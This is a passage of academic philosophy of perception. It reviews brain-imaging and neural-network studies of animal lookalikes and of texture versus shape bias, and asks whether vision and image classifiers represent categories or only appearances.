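Psychologists can test people roughly as Ewert tested toads, by showing them things that look like members of a kind but aren't. Even when people know that a mug shaped like a cow is a mug, part of their visual system might still respond to it as it does to an animal. Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, looked for such a response by scanning people's brains as they viewed pictures, and gave the same pictures to two artificial neural networks.

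The stimuli were nine sets of three pictures. One set showed a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug, and another showed a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. Each "lookalike" had the same use as the ordinary object in its set and was about the same size, but it also had animal features such as eyes, a mouth or limbs.

The researchers analyzed scans from sixteen people, after excluding a seventeenth because of head movement. During scanning, each picture appeared 48 times, for 1.5 seconds each time. In some runs people answered the question "does this image depict a living animal?" and in others "does this image look like an animal?" The correct answers for a cow mug are no and yes, so people had to group the lookalikes with the objects in the first task and with the animals in the second.

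The researchers examined three brain regions. The first was V1, an early visual area that responds to simple features such as edges. The other two were the back (posterior) and front (anterior) parts of the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, which lies on the underside of the brain and belongs to the ventral visual stream.

### Comparing patterns of activity

Nobody can tell just by looking at a scan that a pattern of activity stands for an animal. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by asking which pictures produce similar patterns. In this experiment it had four steps:

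- For each picture, measure how strongly each tiny volume of a brain region responds. This gives a list of numbers.
- For each pair of pictures, calculate the correlation r between their two lists. The dissimilarity of the pair is 1 − r, which is 0 if the lists rise and fall together perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated.
- Put all the dissimilarities in a table. With 27 pictures there are 351 pairs.
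- Correlate this table with another one, which gives the dissimilarities that a hypothesis predicts.

Bracci and colleagues tested an "animacy model", which groups the lookalikes with the ordinary objects and separates both from the animals, and an "appearance model", which groups the lookalikes with the animals and separates both from the ordinary objects. The two models' predictions are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.07), so a region's activity could match either, both or neither.

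The method can also compare systems that have nothing physically in common, because it needs only a table from each. The researchers made one for human judgement by asking people to arrange the pictures on a screen by similarity. They also made tables for VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, two image classifiers trained on about 1.2 million pictures to apply 1,000 labels. These tables came from each network's last layer, which gives a score for every label.

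### Lookalikes in the brain and in the networks

Activity in V1 matched neither model, which suggests that simple differences between the pictures did not produce the result. Activity in the posterior region matched only the appearance model. Activity in the anterior region matched both models, but matched the appearance model better. The t values there, which measure an average effect relative to how much it varies between people, were 8.70 for appearance, 5.36 for animacy and 4.00 for the difference between them.

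The task had no detectable effect on these results. Even while people reported that the lookalikes weren't living animals, activity in both regions grouped them with the animals. A search of the whole brain found no area where the animacy model did better.

People's arrangements of the pictures showed the opposite pattern, correlating at 0.66 with the animacy model and 0.41 with the appearance model. The gap was larger for the networks: VGG-19 correlated at 0.73 with the animacy model and GoogLeNet at 0.55, while both had correlations of about zero with the appearance model. The networks therefore matched people's considered judgements better than they matched activity in people's visual cortex.

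Bracci and colleagues also tested whether responses to each lookalike reflected the specific animal and object it combined. In the anterior region, the response to a duck-shaped kettle was more like the response to the duck than to other animals, but it was not reliably closer to the response to the ordinary kettle than to other objects. People and networks matched the lookalikes with both the corresponding animal and the ordinary object. It is surprising that a region known for object recognition carried so little information about which kind of object each lookalike was.

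### Why the brain result does not settle the matter

All this concerns what a visual system represents. The scans can't show what it is like to see a cow mug, and defenders of both views can agree that the mug looks like a cow.

The brain results seem to favour the sparse view, since the visual areas responded mainly to how things looked and much less to what they were. But "appearance" means something different here from what it means in the philosophical debate. A cow, a butterfly and a duck all look like animals, but they differ in outline and colouring. The visual areas must respond to something fairly abstract to group these animals with each other and with the lookalikes. A defender of the sparse view can say that this is the presence of eyes, limbs and other visible parts, as Bracci and colleagues suggest, while a defender of the rich view can say that the visual areas represent all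 these things as animals and so misrepresent the mug.

The toad's response to cardboard raised the same difficulty, and the answer again depends on a theory of content. Bracci and colleagues speculate that the bias helped our ancestors survive, because mistaking a bush for a lion is safer than the reverse. This explanation fits Millikan's theory well, since it treats the response as a sometimes false warning about animals. Neander could reply that the response does its job whenever something looks like a lion.

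The sparse view also gets no support from the response staying the same in both tasks. Byrne would expect a visual module to ignore what people know about mugs, but the module could still output "animal", which is rich content.

The anterior region also separated the lookalikes from the real animals to some extent, which might mean that it represents the category as well. But it could also have separated them by appearance, since a cow mug has a handle and a glaze and clearly looks different from a cow. Ruling this out would have required lookalikes as perfect as the philosophers' twin-pines.

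### Why the networks may not represent animals either

The networks put the cow mug with the mugs, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But they had learned labels for particular kinds of animal and object, and had not been trained to separate living things from other things. Two pictures are close together in the last layer if they get similar scores for those labels. A cow mug and an ordinary mug could both score highly on labels for containers because both have a rim and a handle.

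The lookalikes resembled the matching ordinary objects in a point-by-point comparison of the pictures. That resemblance can't fully explain the results, because the networks grouped the lookalikes with ordinary objects in general, and activity in V1 did not. But manufactured things may also share more complicated visual features, such as smooth surfaces and regular edges. A network that had learned these features could sort the pictures correctly without representing anything as inanimate.

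The networks may also agree with people without sorting pictures in the same way. Wardle and Baker (2020), in *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*, describe an experiment in which people, monkeys and networks tended to confuse the same kinds of object, but the networks' errors on individual pictures didn't match people's. People had also arranged the cow mugs at their own pace, so they could use everything they knew about mugs. Bracci and colleagues suggest that a speeded task, such as searching for a picture among others, might have matched the visual cortex better.

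### The first fifth of a second

A scanner averages brain activity over seconds, so it can't show whether the brain's response to the lookalikes resembled its response to animals from the start. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, repeated the experiment with 30 people and recorded electrical activity from their scalps, which gives much better timing. They then trained simple programs, called classifiers, to identify from the recordings which kind of picture a person was looking at.

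The classifiers' ability to distinguish lookalikes from ordinary objects first peaked about 108 milliseconds after the picture appeared. At that point they did this almost as well as they distinguished real animals from objects. They were much worse at telling lookalikes from animals, especially between 80 and 272 milliseconds. Signals that reflected what the lookalikes really were appeared later and were weaker, and the task affected only the later part of the response.

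Chen and colleagues conclude that the bias arises in the first forward pass through the visual areas. This makes it unlikely that people first recognised the mug and then thought of cows. It also makes it harder to attribute the difference between brains and networks to the lack of feedback in VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, because the brain seems to produce the bias before feedback could contribute much.

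However, the experiment doesn't show that the early response represents animals, because a fast forward pass could detect eyes and limbs just as easily. If the later signals do carry the category, it is unclear whether they are part of vision or reflect a judgement based on it.

### Faces, bodies and agency

The visual areas may have been responding only to the lookalikes' faces. People often see faces in clouds or toast, an illusion called face pareidolia. Chen and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of objects that produce this illusion. Brain responses to those objects were slightly face-like but still mostly like responses to other objects, whereas the early responses to lookalikes were almost completely animal-like. A rough suggestion of a face therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the responses to lookalikes. But a cow mug has a much clearer face than a piece of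 toast, and often a body too. A better test would use a cow mug with no face, or an ordinary mug with only a realistic cow's face.

Another possibility is that these areas respond to agency, the capacity to act. Earlier studies found that animals people regard as more animate, such as primates, produce responses closer to those for humans, while bugs produce responses closer to those for objects. If that ordering reflected agency, the cow-shaped mug should have produced responses like those for other objects. Bracci and colleagues suggest that responses to bugs might be closer to those for objects because bugs have less prominent faces. Chen and colleagues cite supporting evidence from 2021 work by Ritchie and others, who found that the ordering followed how closely an animal's face and body resemble a human's.

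Still, people can have an impression of agency when nothing they see looks like an animal. For example, two triangles that chase a square seem alive. This doesn't refute the sparse view, because movement is an appearance property too, but it means that experiments with still pictures leave out one way things can look animate.

Boger and Firestone (2026) argue in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images* that the visual system represents animacy itself. They used "visual anagrams", computer-generated pictures that people can see as very different things, such as an animal and an inanimate object. This let them vary animacy while keeping nearly all the simpler visual features the same. Their study is a good answer to the view that the effects of animacy come from texture or fine detail.

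The evidence from visual anagrams is a weaker answer to someone who believes in gestalts. An anagram could work like Jagnow's drawing of a chef and a dog, in which the same marks form a leg in one interpretation and something else in the other. Boger and Firestone also vary whether a picture looks animate, not whether anything is actually alive, so their claim is compatible with Bracci and colleagues' finding that looking like an animal affects the visual system more than being one.

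We should be careful about applying this to pines. In their review *Understanding Human Object Vision* (2023), Bracci and Op de Beeck point out that researchers have found strongly selective brain regions for only a few categories, including faces, bodies and places, and none for cars or flowers. Finer patterns of activity distinguish many more categories, though, and the same areas carry information about many properties, from simple visual ones to meanings. So the visual cortex might favour appearance with cow mugs and still represent some categories in other cases.

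### Networks that group the mug with the cow

Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, investigated what would make a network treat lookalikes the way the brain does. They started with AlexNet, an older image classifier, and compared versions with different training or connections. They tested each network on 99 new pictures, 33 each of animals, lookalikes and ordinary objects. The table gives each network's correlation with the two models that Bracci and colleagues used.

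| Network | Lookalikes with objects (animacy model) | Lookalikes with animals (appearance model) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Retrained on animals and objects | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Trained to rely on shape more than texture | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Trained on categories common in daily life | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| With feedback connections | 0.60 | 0.09 |
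| CLIP, which learns from pictures and text | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Retrained to class lookalikes with animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |

Only the network trained to class lookalikes with animals clearly grouped them as the brain does. It also matched the anterior region best, with a correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.08 for the standard network. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, put the lookalikes about halfway between animals and objects, but matched the anterior region no better than the standard network. Duyck and colleagues add that the organisers of a 2024 competition tested a varied collection of other models, which consistently grouped lookalikes with objects.

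These results weaken some simple explanations. The version that relied mostly on shape, rather than heavily on texture as such networks often do, still grouped the lookalikes with the objects. Training on faces and bodies didn't change the grouping either, but that training used a fairly small set of pictures and altered only the last two layers, so it was hardly comparable to a child's visual experience.

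The network's grouping of lookalikes with animals is less impressive because people had trained it to do so. Duyck and colleagues reply that it also did this with pictures outside its training set, and that nobody had trained it to match the brain. This shows that learning could produce the bias, and they think it probably does in people, since many infants encounter toy animals before real ones. But they admit that the bias could also have evolved.

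If children learn the bias, its content becomes even harder to determine. Parents call a toy duck a duck. A child who learns from them might represent toy ducks as real ducks, or she might learn a broader category that includes both, in which case her visual system makes no mistake about the toy. The retrained network has the same ambiguity. It learned a single label for animals and lookalikes, so we could say that the label means "animal-like thing" and that the network classifies the cow mug correctly.

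### Predicting visual cortex from captions

Another group of experiments seems to favour the rich view, because they connect activity in the visual areas with language. In *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2022) used brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. Their only task was to say whether they had seen each photograph before. Other people had written captions for the photographs, and a language model turned each caption into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, so that captions with similar meanings got similar lists.

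The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare these embeddings with brain activity. Photographs with similar captions tended to produce similar activity, in the ventral stream and beyond. The captions also matched the activity better than lists of the objects in each photograph. Doerig and colleagues think this is because captions also describe what things are like, as in "a sleepy tiger", and how they are related.

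They also worked backwards from scans to captions, using activity from across the brain to predict an embedding and then searching 3.1 million sentences for the one with the closest embedding. The sentences often described the photographs well. The method used only weighted sums, so the information must already have been in the brain activity in a fairly accessible form. But the fact that a program can extract information about a tiger from the brain doesn't show that the visual system represents tigers, just as a correlation with worms doesn't show what a toad represents.

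Doerig and colleagues conclude that describing scenes may be a central aim of vision. We should be cautious about this because the captions matched activity better than the lists of objects did even in early visual areas, including V1, and it would be odd to conclude that V1 represents what a caption describes. Doerig and colleagues suggest that later areas send information about meaning back to earlier ones, and they found that a network with feedback matched early visual areas better than one without it. But captions also carry a lot of information about simple visual features. A photograph whose caption mentions a surfer probably contains water and a horizon, so photographs with similar captions will often look alike.

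Their comparison of two trained networks is better evidence. Both networks received photographs, but one was trained to produce caption embeddings and the other to list the objects. The one trained on captions matched brain activity better, so describing whole scenes does seem to encourage more brain-like processing. But this doesn't show that the brain represents categories. To distinguish a man riding a horse from a man beside one, a network has to track posture and position, which are appearance properties. The caption-trained network also matched brain activity better than the caption embeddings did, which suggests that the visual areas represent things the captions leave out.

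*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that these matches don't depend on people having seen the photographs they described. People who had never seen the photographs judged how similar the captions were, and their judgements predicted activity in much the same high-level visual areas as other people's judgements of the photographs did. But someone who reads about a beach knows roughly what beaches look like, and may use that knowledge to compare it with a desert.

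### What makes a caption predictive

Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, investigated which features of captions matter. For 906 photographs that all eight people had seen, they compared human-written captions with captions from five models that can describe pictures. Five language models trained only on text turned the captions into embeddings, which the researchers used to predict activity in brain areas selective for faces, bodies and places.

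The best captions predicted activity almost as well as measurements that vision models computed from the photographs. Captions by people did worst. The most successful captions came from three models that wrote about 30 words instead of 11 and used more words for visible things, such as a train's "distinctive yellow and black livery". If captions predict better when they describe appearance in more detail, their success may depend partly on appearance. But length and visual detail can't fully explain the differences, because short captions from one model also did slightly better than the human ones. Averaging five human captions for each photograph removed much of the human captions' disadvantage.

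Even with identical captions, language models trained to capture the meaning of whole passages predicted activity in these areas better than models trained to predict the next word. Bavaresco and colleagues infer that representing a caption's meaning well helps to predict this activity. That seems right, but the meaning of a caption about a yellow train includes the train's color, so a model that represents meaning better will also represent the described appearances better.

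In a representational similarity analysis, both the captions and the vision models explained less than half of the similarity structure that could be explained given the quality of the scans. Caption embeddings matched people's judgements of how similar the photographs were much better than they matched the scans, and some outperformed every vision model on those judgements. Bracci and colleagues found a similar difference between people's judgements and the responses of their visual cortex.

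Ordinary photographs can't show whether captions succeed because of categories or appearances, since most things people call cows look like cows. Someone could try the same method on the lookalikes with two captions for each, one naming only what the thing is ("a mug") and the other describing only how it looks ("something with a cow's face and legs"). The results so far suggest that the second caption would predict ventral stream activity better. Even then, a defender of the rich view could point out that this caption describes the mug by mentioning a cow.

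## A cat with the skin of an elephant

Most image classifiers put the cow mug with the mugs, but they may do so because of its handle and glaze. To find out what a network's labels stand for, we need to know how it gets from a picture to a label, and what it does when the usual signs of a category conflict. This question is about representation, so it doesn't matter here whether networks experience anything.

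### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150,000 numbers. Many of the networks in these experiments are convolutional, which means they process a picture with filters, or small grids of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each number there by the matching weight, adds up the results and moves on to the next patch.

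Suppose a filter covers two pixels by two, with weights of +1 on the left and −1 on the right. If the left-hand pixels have a brightness of 9 and the right-hand ones a brightness of 1, the result is

9 + 9 − 1 − 1 = 16.

On an evenly lit patch the result is 0, so this filter detects vertical edges that are brighter on the left. Filters in the next layer work on the first layer's results, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners and stripes. Later layers respond to more complicated patterns over larger areas, which researchers call features. The last layer has one unit for each label. Each unit adds up the features using its own weights, and the program turns the totals into percentages that sum to 100.

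During training, the program classifies a labelled photograph, and a procedure then adjusts every weight slightly so that the correct label would have received a higher percentage. The photographs usually come from a collection called ImageNet. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) explain in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that a network learns from the data alone which features matter and how to combine them. In 2012 AlexNet's five best guesses left out the correct label for 16.4 per cent of new photographs, and later networks got this below 1 per cent. But Wichmann and Geirhos add that the decisions of such networks remain largely opaque, because they depend on millions of connections. We can't tell from a high score which features produced it.

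### Texture against shape

Many researchers used to assume that networks combine edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. The best-known example has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network, gave the original photograph of the cat 71 per cent for "tabby cat". It gave the altered one 64 per cent for "Indian elephant", and its next two labels were a kind of lemur and a black swan.

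The researchers made 1,280 pictures of this kind from 16 everyday categories. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of the categories. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

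Geirhos and colleagues then redid the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. The preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training pictures rather than the network's design. Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs doesn't require much sensitivity to shape. One network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how distant patches fit together, still had the correct label among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of the photographs.

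### Glass animals and scrambled shapes

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of VGG-19 on images in which an object's normal texture was removed or replaced. The network's first choice was wrong for all 20 photographs of glass figurines. It labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". Its first choice was also wrong for all 40 outline drawings, and its top five guesses included the correct label for only two. People recognised all the outlines easily.

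VGG-19 did better with solid black silhouettes. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 20 out of 40. This number fell to nine when the same silhouettes were red. For example, the network got a black cannon right, but its guesses for a red one included "fire engine".

To find out which features of the silhouettes VGG-19 was using, Baker and colleagues cut up six of them and rearranged the parts. The network still had the correct label among its five best guesses for five of the six. Ten people who saw each scrambled shape for a second could name only 28 per cent. The researchers then gave the original six shapes jagged edges, which changed the details of the outline but kept the overall shape. The network got none of these right, while another ten people named 92 per cent.

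Six shapes is a small sample, but the difference between people and the network is very large. Baker and colleagues conclude that the network responds to short stretches of contour and not to how they fit together. If so, it didn't even represent gestalts, at least as Jagnow describes them, and the usual dispute about whether perception represents a category or only a gestalt would hardly apply to it.

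### A dispute about what counts as texture

The claim that networks prefer texture became influential, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original test was unfair. Style transfer copies colours and bits of outline along with the texture. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape does. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

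Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. To disturb shape, they cut each picture into a grid of 9 large or 36 small pieces and shuffled them. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping the main edges. Twenty people and 12 networks classified the altered pictures. The table gives each one's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals.

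| | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Smoothing the texture harmed the basic ResNet-50 much less than shuffling small pieces did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relied mostly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training greatly reduces this reliance. They admit that smoothing leaves some texture behind and that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces.

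The disagreement is smaller than the titles of the two papers suggest. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture, so their textures can contain small shapes, which Burgert and colleagues count as shape. On either description, the older networks depended heavily on small details, as Baker and colleagues also found. The results with nine pieces are weaker evidence about overall shape than they may seem, because people did almost as well with them as with the original pictures. People do perceive overall shapes, but evidently they can also recognise a bear from a few large pieces in the wrong order.

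### Newer networks and better tests

The usual shape score is also hard to interpret. If a network gives n<sub>s</sub> answers that match the shape and n<sub>t</sub> that match the texture, its score is

n<sub>s</sub> / (n<sub>s</sub> + n<sub>t</sub>).

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score, 0.8, as one that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent. A network's score can even rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. Researchers also usually ignore any answer outside the 16 categories. When all 1,000 labels were available, the first choice of standard convolutional networks matched the shape in only 4 per cent of the original pictures, the texture in 21 per cent, and neither in most of them.

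Kim and colleagues made a new test that shows shapes and textures separately. It uses things that people recognise mainly by their shape, such as hourglasses, or mainly by their texture, such as strawberries. A network scores 1 for a picture if it ranks the correct label first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. On this test a standard ResNet-50 had no clear preference, while two families of larger networks, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, preferred shape. The test measures how well a network can use each kind of information on its own, so it doesn't show which kind the network would follow when the two conflict, as they do in the picture of a cat with elephant skin.

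Training can also bring networks close to people on the original test. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated the way eyesight develops from birth by training networks on pictures that were blurred, faint and colourless at first and gradually became clearer. One version chose the shape 90 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent after ordinary training and about 88 per cent for four- to six-year-old children.

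Other methods also move networks towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) shows this for small classifiers trained with help from language, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that networks that learn to generate pictures lean more towards shape than traditional convolutional ones. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a network whose choices approach people's, but warns, citing Burgert and colleagues, that preferring shape when it conflicts with texture isn't the same as relying on shape.

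A network can also rely more on shape than texture without being good at recognising overall shape. Lu and colleagues tested this with scenes whose contents, such as trees and buildings, together form the shape of another object. Their best network identified 36 per cent of the hidden shapes. A network trained on restyled photographs, as in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, identified only 14 per cent, despite its high shape score. GPT-4o identified 15 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21 per cent, even when instructed to look for a shape. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures don't show what the best systems can do now.

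In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) gave 86 models a stricter test, using pictures similar to those Boger and Firestone used to study animacy. Both pictures in a pair are made of the same 16 square patches, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it classifies both correctly, which it can't do from the patches alone. The best models scored nearly as well as people. Of two models with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, about 75 per cent, one trained only on labelled photographs got 24 per cent of the pairs right, while one trained on pictures with text got 78 per cent. Methods that raise the usual shape score, such as training on restyled photographs, made little or no difference on this test.

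Some networks are now sensitive to something very like a gestalt, so it is no longer true, if it ever was, that networks in general recognise textures and not shapes. But the arrangement of a wolf's parts is still an appearance property, so a model could pass this test without representing anything as a wolf.

### The unit labelled "cat"

Imagine a network with a unit labelled "cat", and give it 1,000 ordinary photographs, half of them of cats. The unit fires for 475 of the 500 cats and for 25 of the 500 other things. It is right about 475 cats and right to stay silent about 475 other things, so its accuracy is

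(475 + 475) / 1,000 = 95%.

Now give it 200 pictures made by style transfer. In 100 of them a cat's shape has the texture of something else, and in the other 100 something else's shape has a cat's texture. The unit fires for only 5 of the cat shapes, but for 95 of the other shapes. If shape determines the correct answer, the unit is right about 5 pictures of each sort:

(5 + 5) / 200 = 5%.

The unit's weights haven't changed. If texture determines the correct answer, the unit correctly fires for 95 pictures and correctly stays silent for 95, so its accuracy is again 95 per cent. The simplest explanation is that it detected cat texture all along. The ordinary photographs couldn't reveal this because cats and cat fur nearly always appeared together, as teacups and the teacup gestalt do.

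Even if the unit went by shape, that wouldn't show that it represents cats, because a stone cat has a cat's shape and isn't a cat. Fur isn't decisive either, since a hairless sphynx is still a cat. The 5 per cent score counts as failure only if we assume that anything with a cat's shape is a cat. A unit retrained to score 95 per cent by shape would sort these pictures more as people do, but a defender of the sparse view could say that it had only switched from one appearance property to another.

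### What a network would have to do

If a network represents cats, a separately trained classifier should at least be able to decode the category from the network's internal activity. This is a low standard, because a classifier trained on ordinary photographs might rely on signs of fur and so decode only a texture.

The network may also carry information that it doesn't use. If a separate classifier could pick out the cat shapes among the 200 altered pictures from activity in the layer just before the "cat" unit, the network would contain information about cat shapes, although the unit didn't respond to it. Burgert and colleagues mention earlier studies in which the deeper layers contained information about shape that the networks didn't consistently use to classify. Baker and colleagues call this the "latency problem", because a network that doesn't use shape may still have recorded it.

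To show that a network uses some information, an experimenter has to interfere with the network, as Ewert's group did with the toad's brain by damaging its pretectum. Doshi and colleagues did this with a version of DINOv2, which divides a picture into patches and lets each patch draw on information from the others. The model became much worse at the rearranged pictures when they restricted patches in the middle layers to their near neighbours, but did about as well as before when they let those patches draw only on distant ones. This is good evidence that the model recognises these objects by combining information from widely separated parts, but it concerns the arrangement of parts rather than the category. A similar test for categories would remove whatever activity lets a classifier decode "cat", leave the information about shape and fur in place, and check whether the network's answers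 change. That may be impossible if the network's information about cats consists entirely of information about their shape and fur.

We also need pictures of cats that look unusual and of things that resemble cats but aren't. A unit that represents cats should respond to a sphynx, a wet cat and a cat seen from behind, but not to a fur hat or a plush toy. We can test whether its response still matches the category when any one aspect of the usual look changes. We can't expect it to distinguish a cat from a perfect replica, because the two photographs would have the same pixel values, and people would fail too.

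Passing this test would rule out simple explanations, such as the one that appeals to fur, but not every explanation that appeals to appearance. As with Green's dogs, one can always suggest that the unit responds to a long list of looks instead. The list becomes longer and less natural as the cats become more varied and the lookalikes better, but no number of correct answers can rule it out. We also need a theory of content to decide which of the unit's responses are errors.

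### A target is not yet a content

On the strict informational account, the unit, like the toad's cells, is never wrong. If its content is instead whatever it correlates with best, the content depends on which pictures it is shown. Of the things that make it fire, 95 per cent are cats in the ordinary photographs, but only 5 per cent even have a cat's shape in the altered ones.

Neander's account can apply to networks if training can give a unit a function, as natural selection does. Green's test would then favour texture, because the unit usually fires when an image has a cat's texture but not its shape, and usually stays silent when it has the shape but not the texture. So the unit's function is probably to respond to cat texture, in which case it makes no mistake when it fires at a dog with a cat's fur.

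Millikan would ask what uses the signal. Suppose the unit opens a cat flap when it fires. The flap does its job only if the animal outside is a cat, so the signal means that a cat is there, and the dog causes an error. This makes the content depend on something outside the network. The same unit might mean something else, or nothing, in a laboratory where a program only counts its correct answers.

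The trainers attached the word "cat" to the unit and count it as wrong whenever it fires at something else, but this doesn't settle whether the unit represents cats or only how cats look. The label enters the training only as a number, such as 17. The network would have ended up with the same weights if the trainers had thought of number 17 as "cat-like thing" or "thing with cat fur", as long as they had attached it to the same photographs.

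The label gives the network a target, but what the network learns in order to reach it may be quite different. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and others added to each training picture a single pixel that gave away its category, and the networks learned to rely on the pixel. Their target was still to identify planes, for example, but it would be strange to say that a unit responding to a pixel represented planes.

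Someone could insist that the target does determine the content, and that such a unit misrepresents a picture as a plane whenever the pixel is in the wrong place. This isn't absurd, since externalists already think that two internally identical states can differ in content because of their history, and trainers' intentions are part of a network's history. But the view needs some limit, because large networks can memorise labels randomly assigned to photographs. A network trained this way would have a unit with the target "cat" whose firing didn't depend on whether the photograph showed a cat.

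### Abstract categories

The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes the best-known case that networks form abstract categories. In 2018 he argued that they solve an old problem for empiricists such as John Locke, who thought that people get their general ideas from experience. The problem is to explain how a person who sees only particular triangles could extract from them an idea that applies to all triangles, including equilateral ones and ones with three unequal sides.

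Buckner uses the term "transformational abstraction" for the process that removes the effects of "nuisance variation", such as changes in an object's position or orientation. He thinks convolutional networks show how this process can work. A filter detects a combination of simpler features, such as two edges that meet. Many networks then use pooling, which keeps the strongest response among neighbouring positions and discards its exact location. After many rounds of filtering and pooling, the network's response to a chair changes little when the chair moves or turns.

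We can picture each photograph as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit in a layer. The points for chairs are mixed with those for other things in the early layers, but in the late layers they lie together, so a flat boundary can separate them from the rest. The network has grouped chairs whose raw pixels are quite different, without anyone giving it a definition of a chair.

This is a good argument that networks have perceptual categories, but it doesn't follow that they represent the property of being a chair or a cat. A unit that responds to cat fur anywhere in a picture, in any light, has also discarded much nuisance variation. Pooling makes this easy because it discards some of the information about where things are. Baker's results with scrambled silhouettes suggest that VGG-19 had discarded even the arrangement of an object's parts. Buckner's account explains how a network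 could come to represent something abstract, but we need other evidence to find out what the network represents.

### Missing objects

Bowers and his colleagues are much more sceptical. In a long critique of networks as models of human vision, they argue that researchers have relied too much on how well networks predict brain activity and people's answers for large collections of pictures. In such collections, shape, texture and category usually go together, so a network can predict well while using different features from people. They prefer experiments that change one feature at a time, and argue that networks behave quite unlike people in many of these. They stress that networks often fail to represent the relations between an object's parts and don't group parts of an image into whole objects as people do.

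They are right about the method. In the worked example, the unit's 95 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs would have misled anyone who tested nothing else. Their claim about relations between parts now looks weaker. The best models in the study by Doshi and colleagues must track how parts fit together, because nothing else in those pictures distinguishes the wolf from the elephant. The models may still not do this the way people do.

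Benjamin Peters and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte raised a different worry in 2021. They argue that human vision divides a scene into objects, and that people keep representing an object when it is partly or fully hidden. When a cat walks behind a sofa, a person still represents it and expects it to come out at the other end. Peters and Kriegeskorte say that networks that label pictures depend on the current input. When the cat disappears from the picture, the network's score for "cat" drops, and nothing in the network represents the hidden animal.

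This is true of a classifier that handles one photograph at a time, although a system that processes video could do better. But a system may be able to represent categories without representing objects. McClelland thinks people can see a place as a forest, and a forest isn't an object that people track while it is hidden. A network might register that there is cat in the picture, as a person might register that there is fog, without representing any particular thing as a cat.

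That would still be less than Siegel claims for the woodcutter, who sees a particular tree as a pine, and less than people seem to do with the altered cat. They choose between "cat" and "elephant" only because the experimenter makes them. Until then, they can see a single thing with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A network might have decodable features for the shape and for the skin without anything that assigns them to the same animal.

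## Models that connect images with words

In a classifier's training, the label "cat" is only a number. Image-text models learn from sentences in which "cat" appears near words such as "purr", "vet" and "sofa", so they might represent categories even if classifiers represent only appearances. The question here is again only what these models represent.

### Two ways to join pictures and words

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. We can think of the lists as arrows in a single space. If u is the arrow for a picture and v the arrow for a text, their similarity is

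(u · v) / (|u| |v|).

This similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training adjusts CLIP's weights on batches of pictures and their captions so that each picture becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the other captions in the batch. To classify a new picture, someone writes a caption for each option, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and picks the one most similar to the picture.

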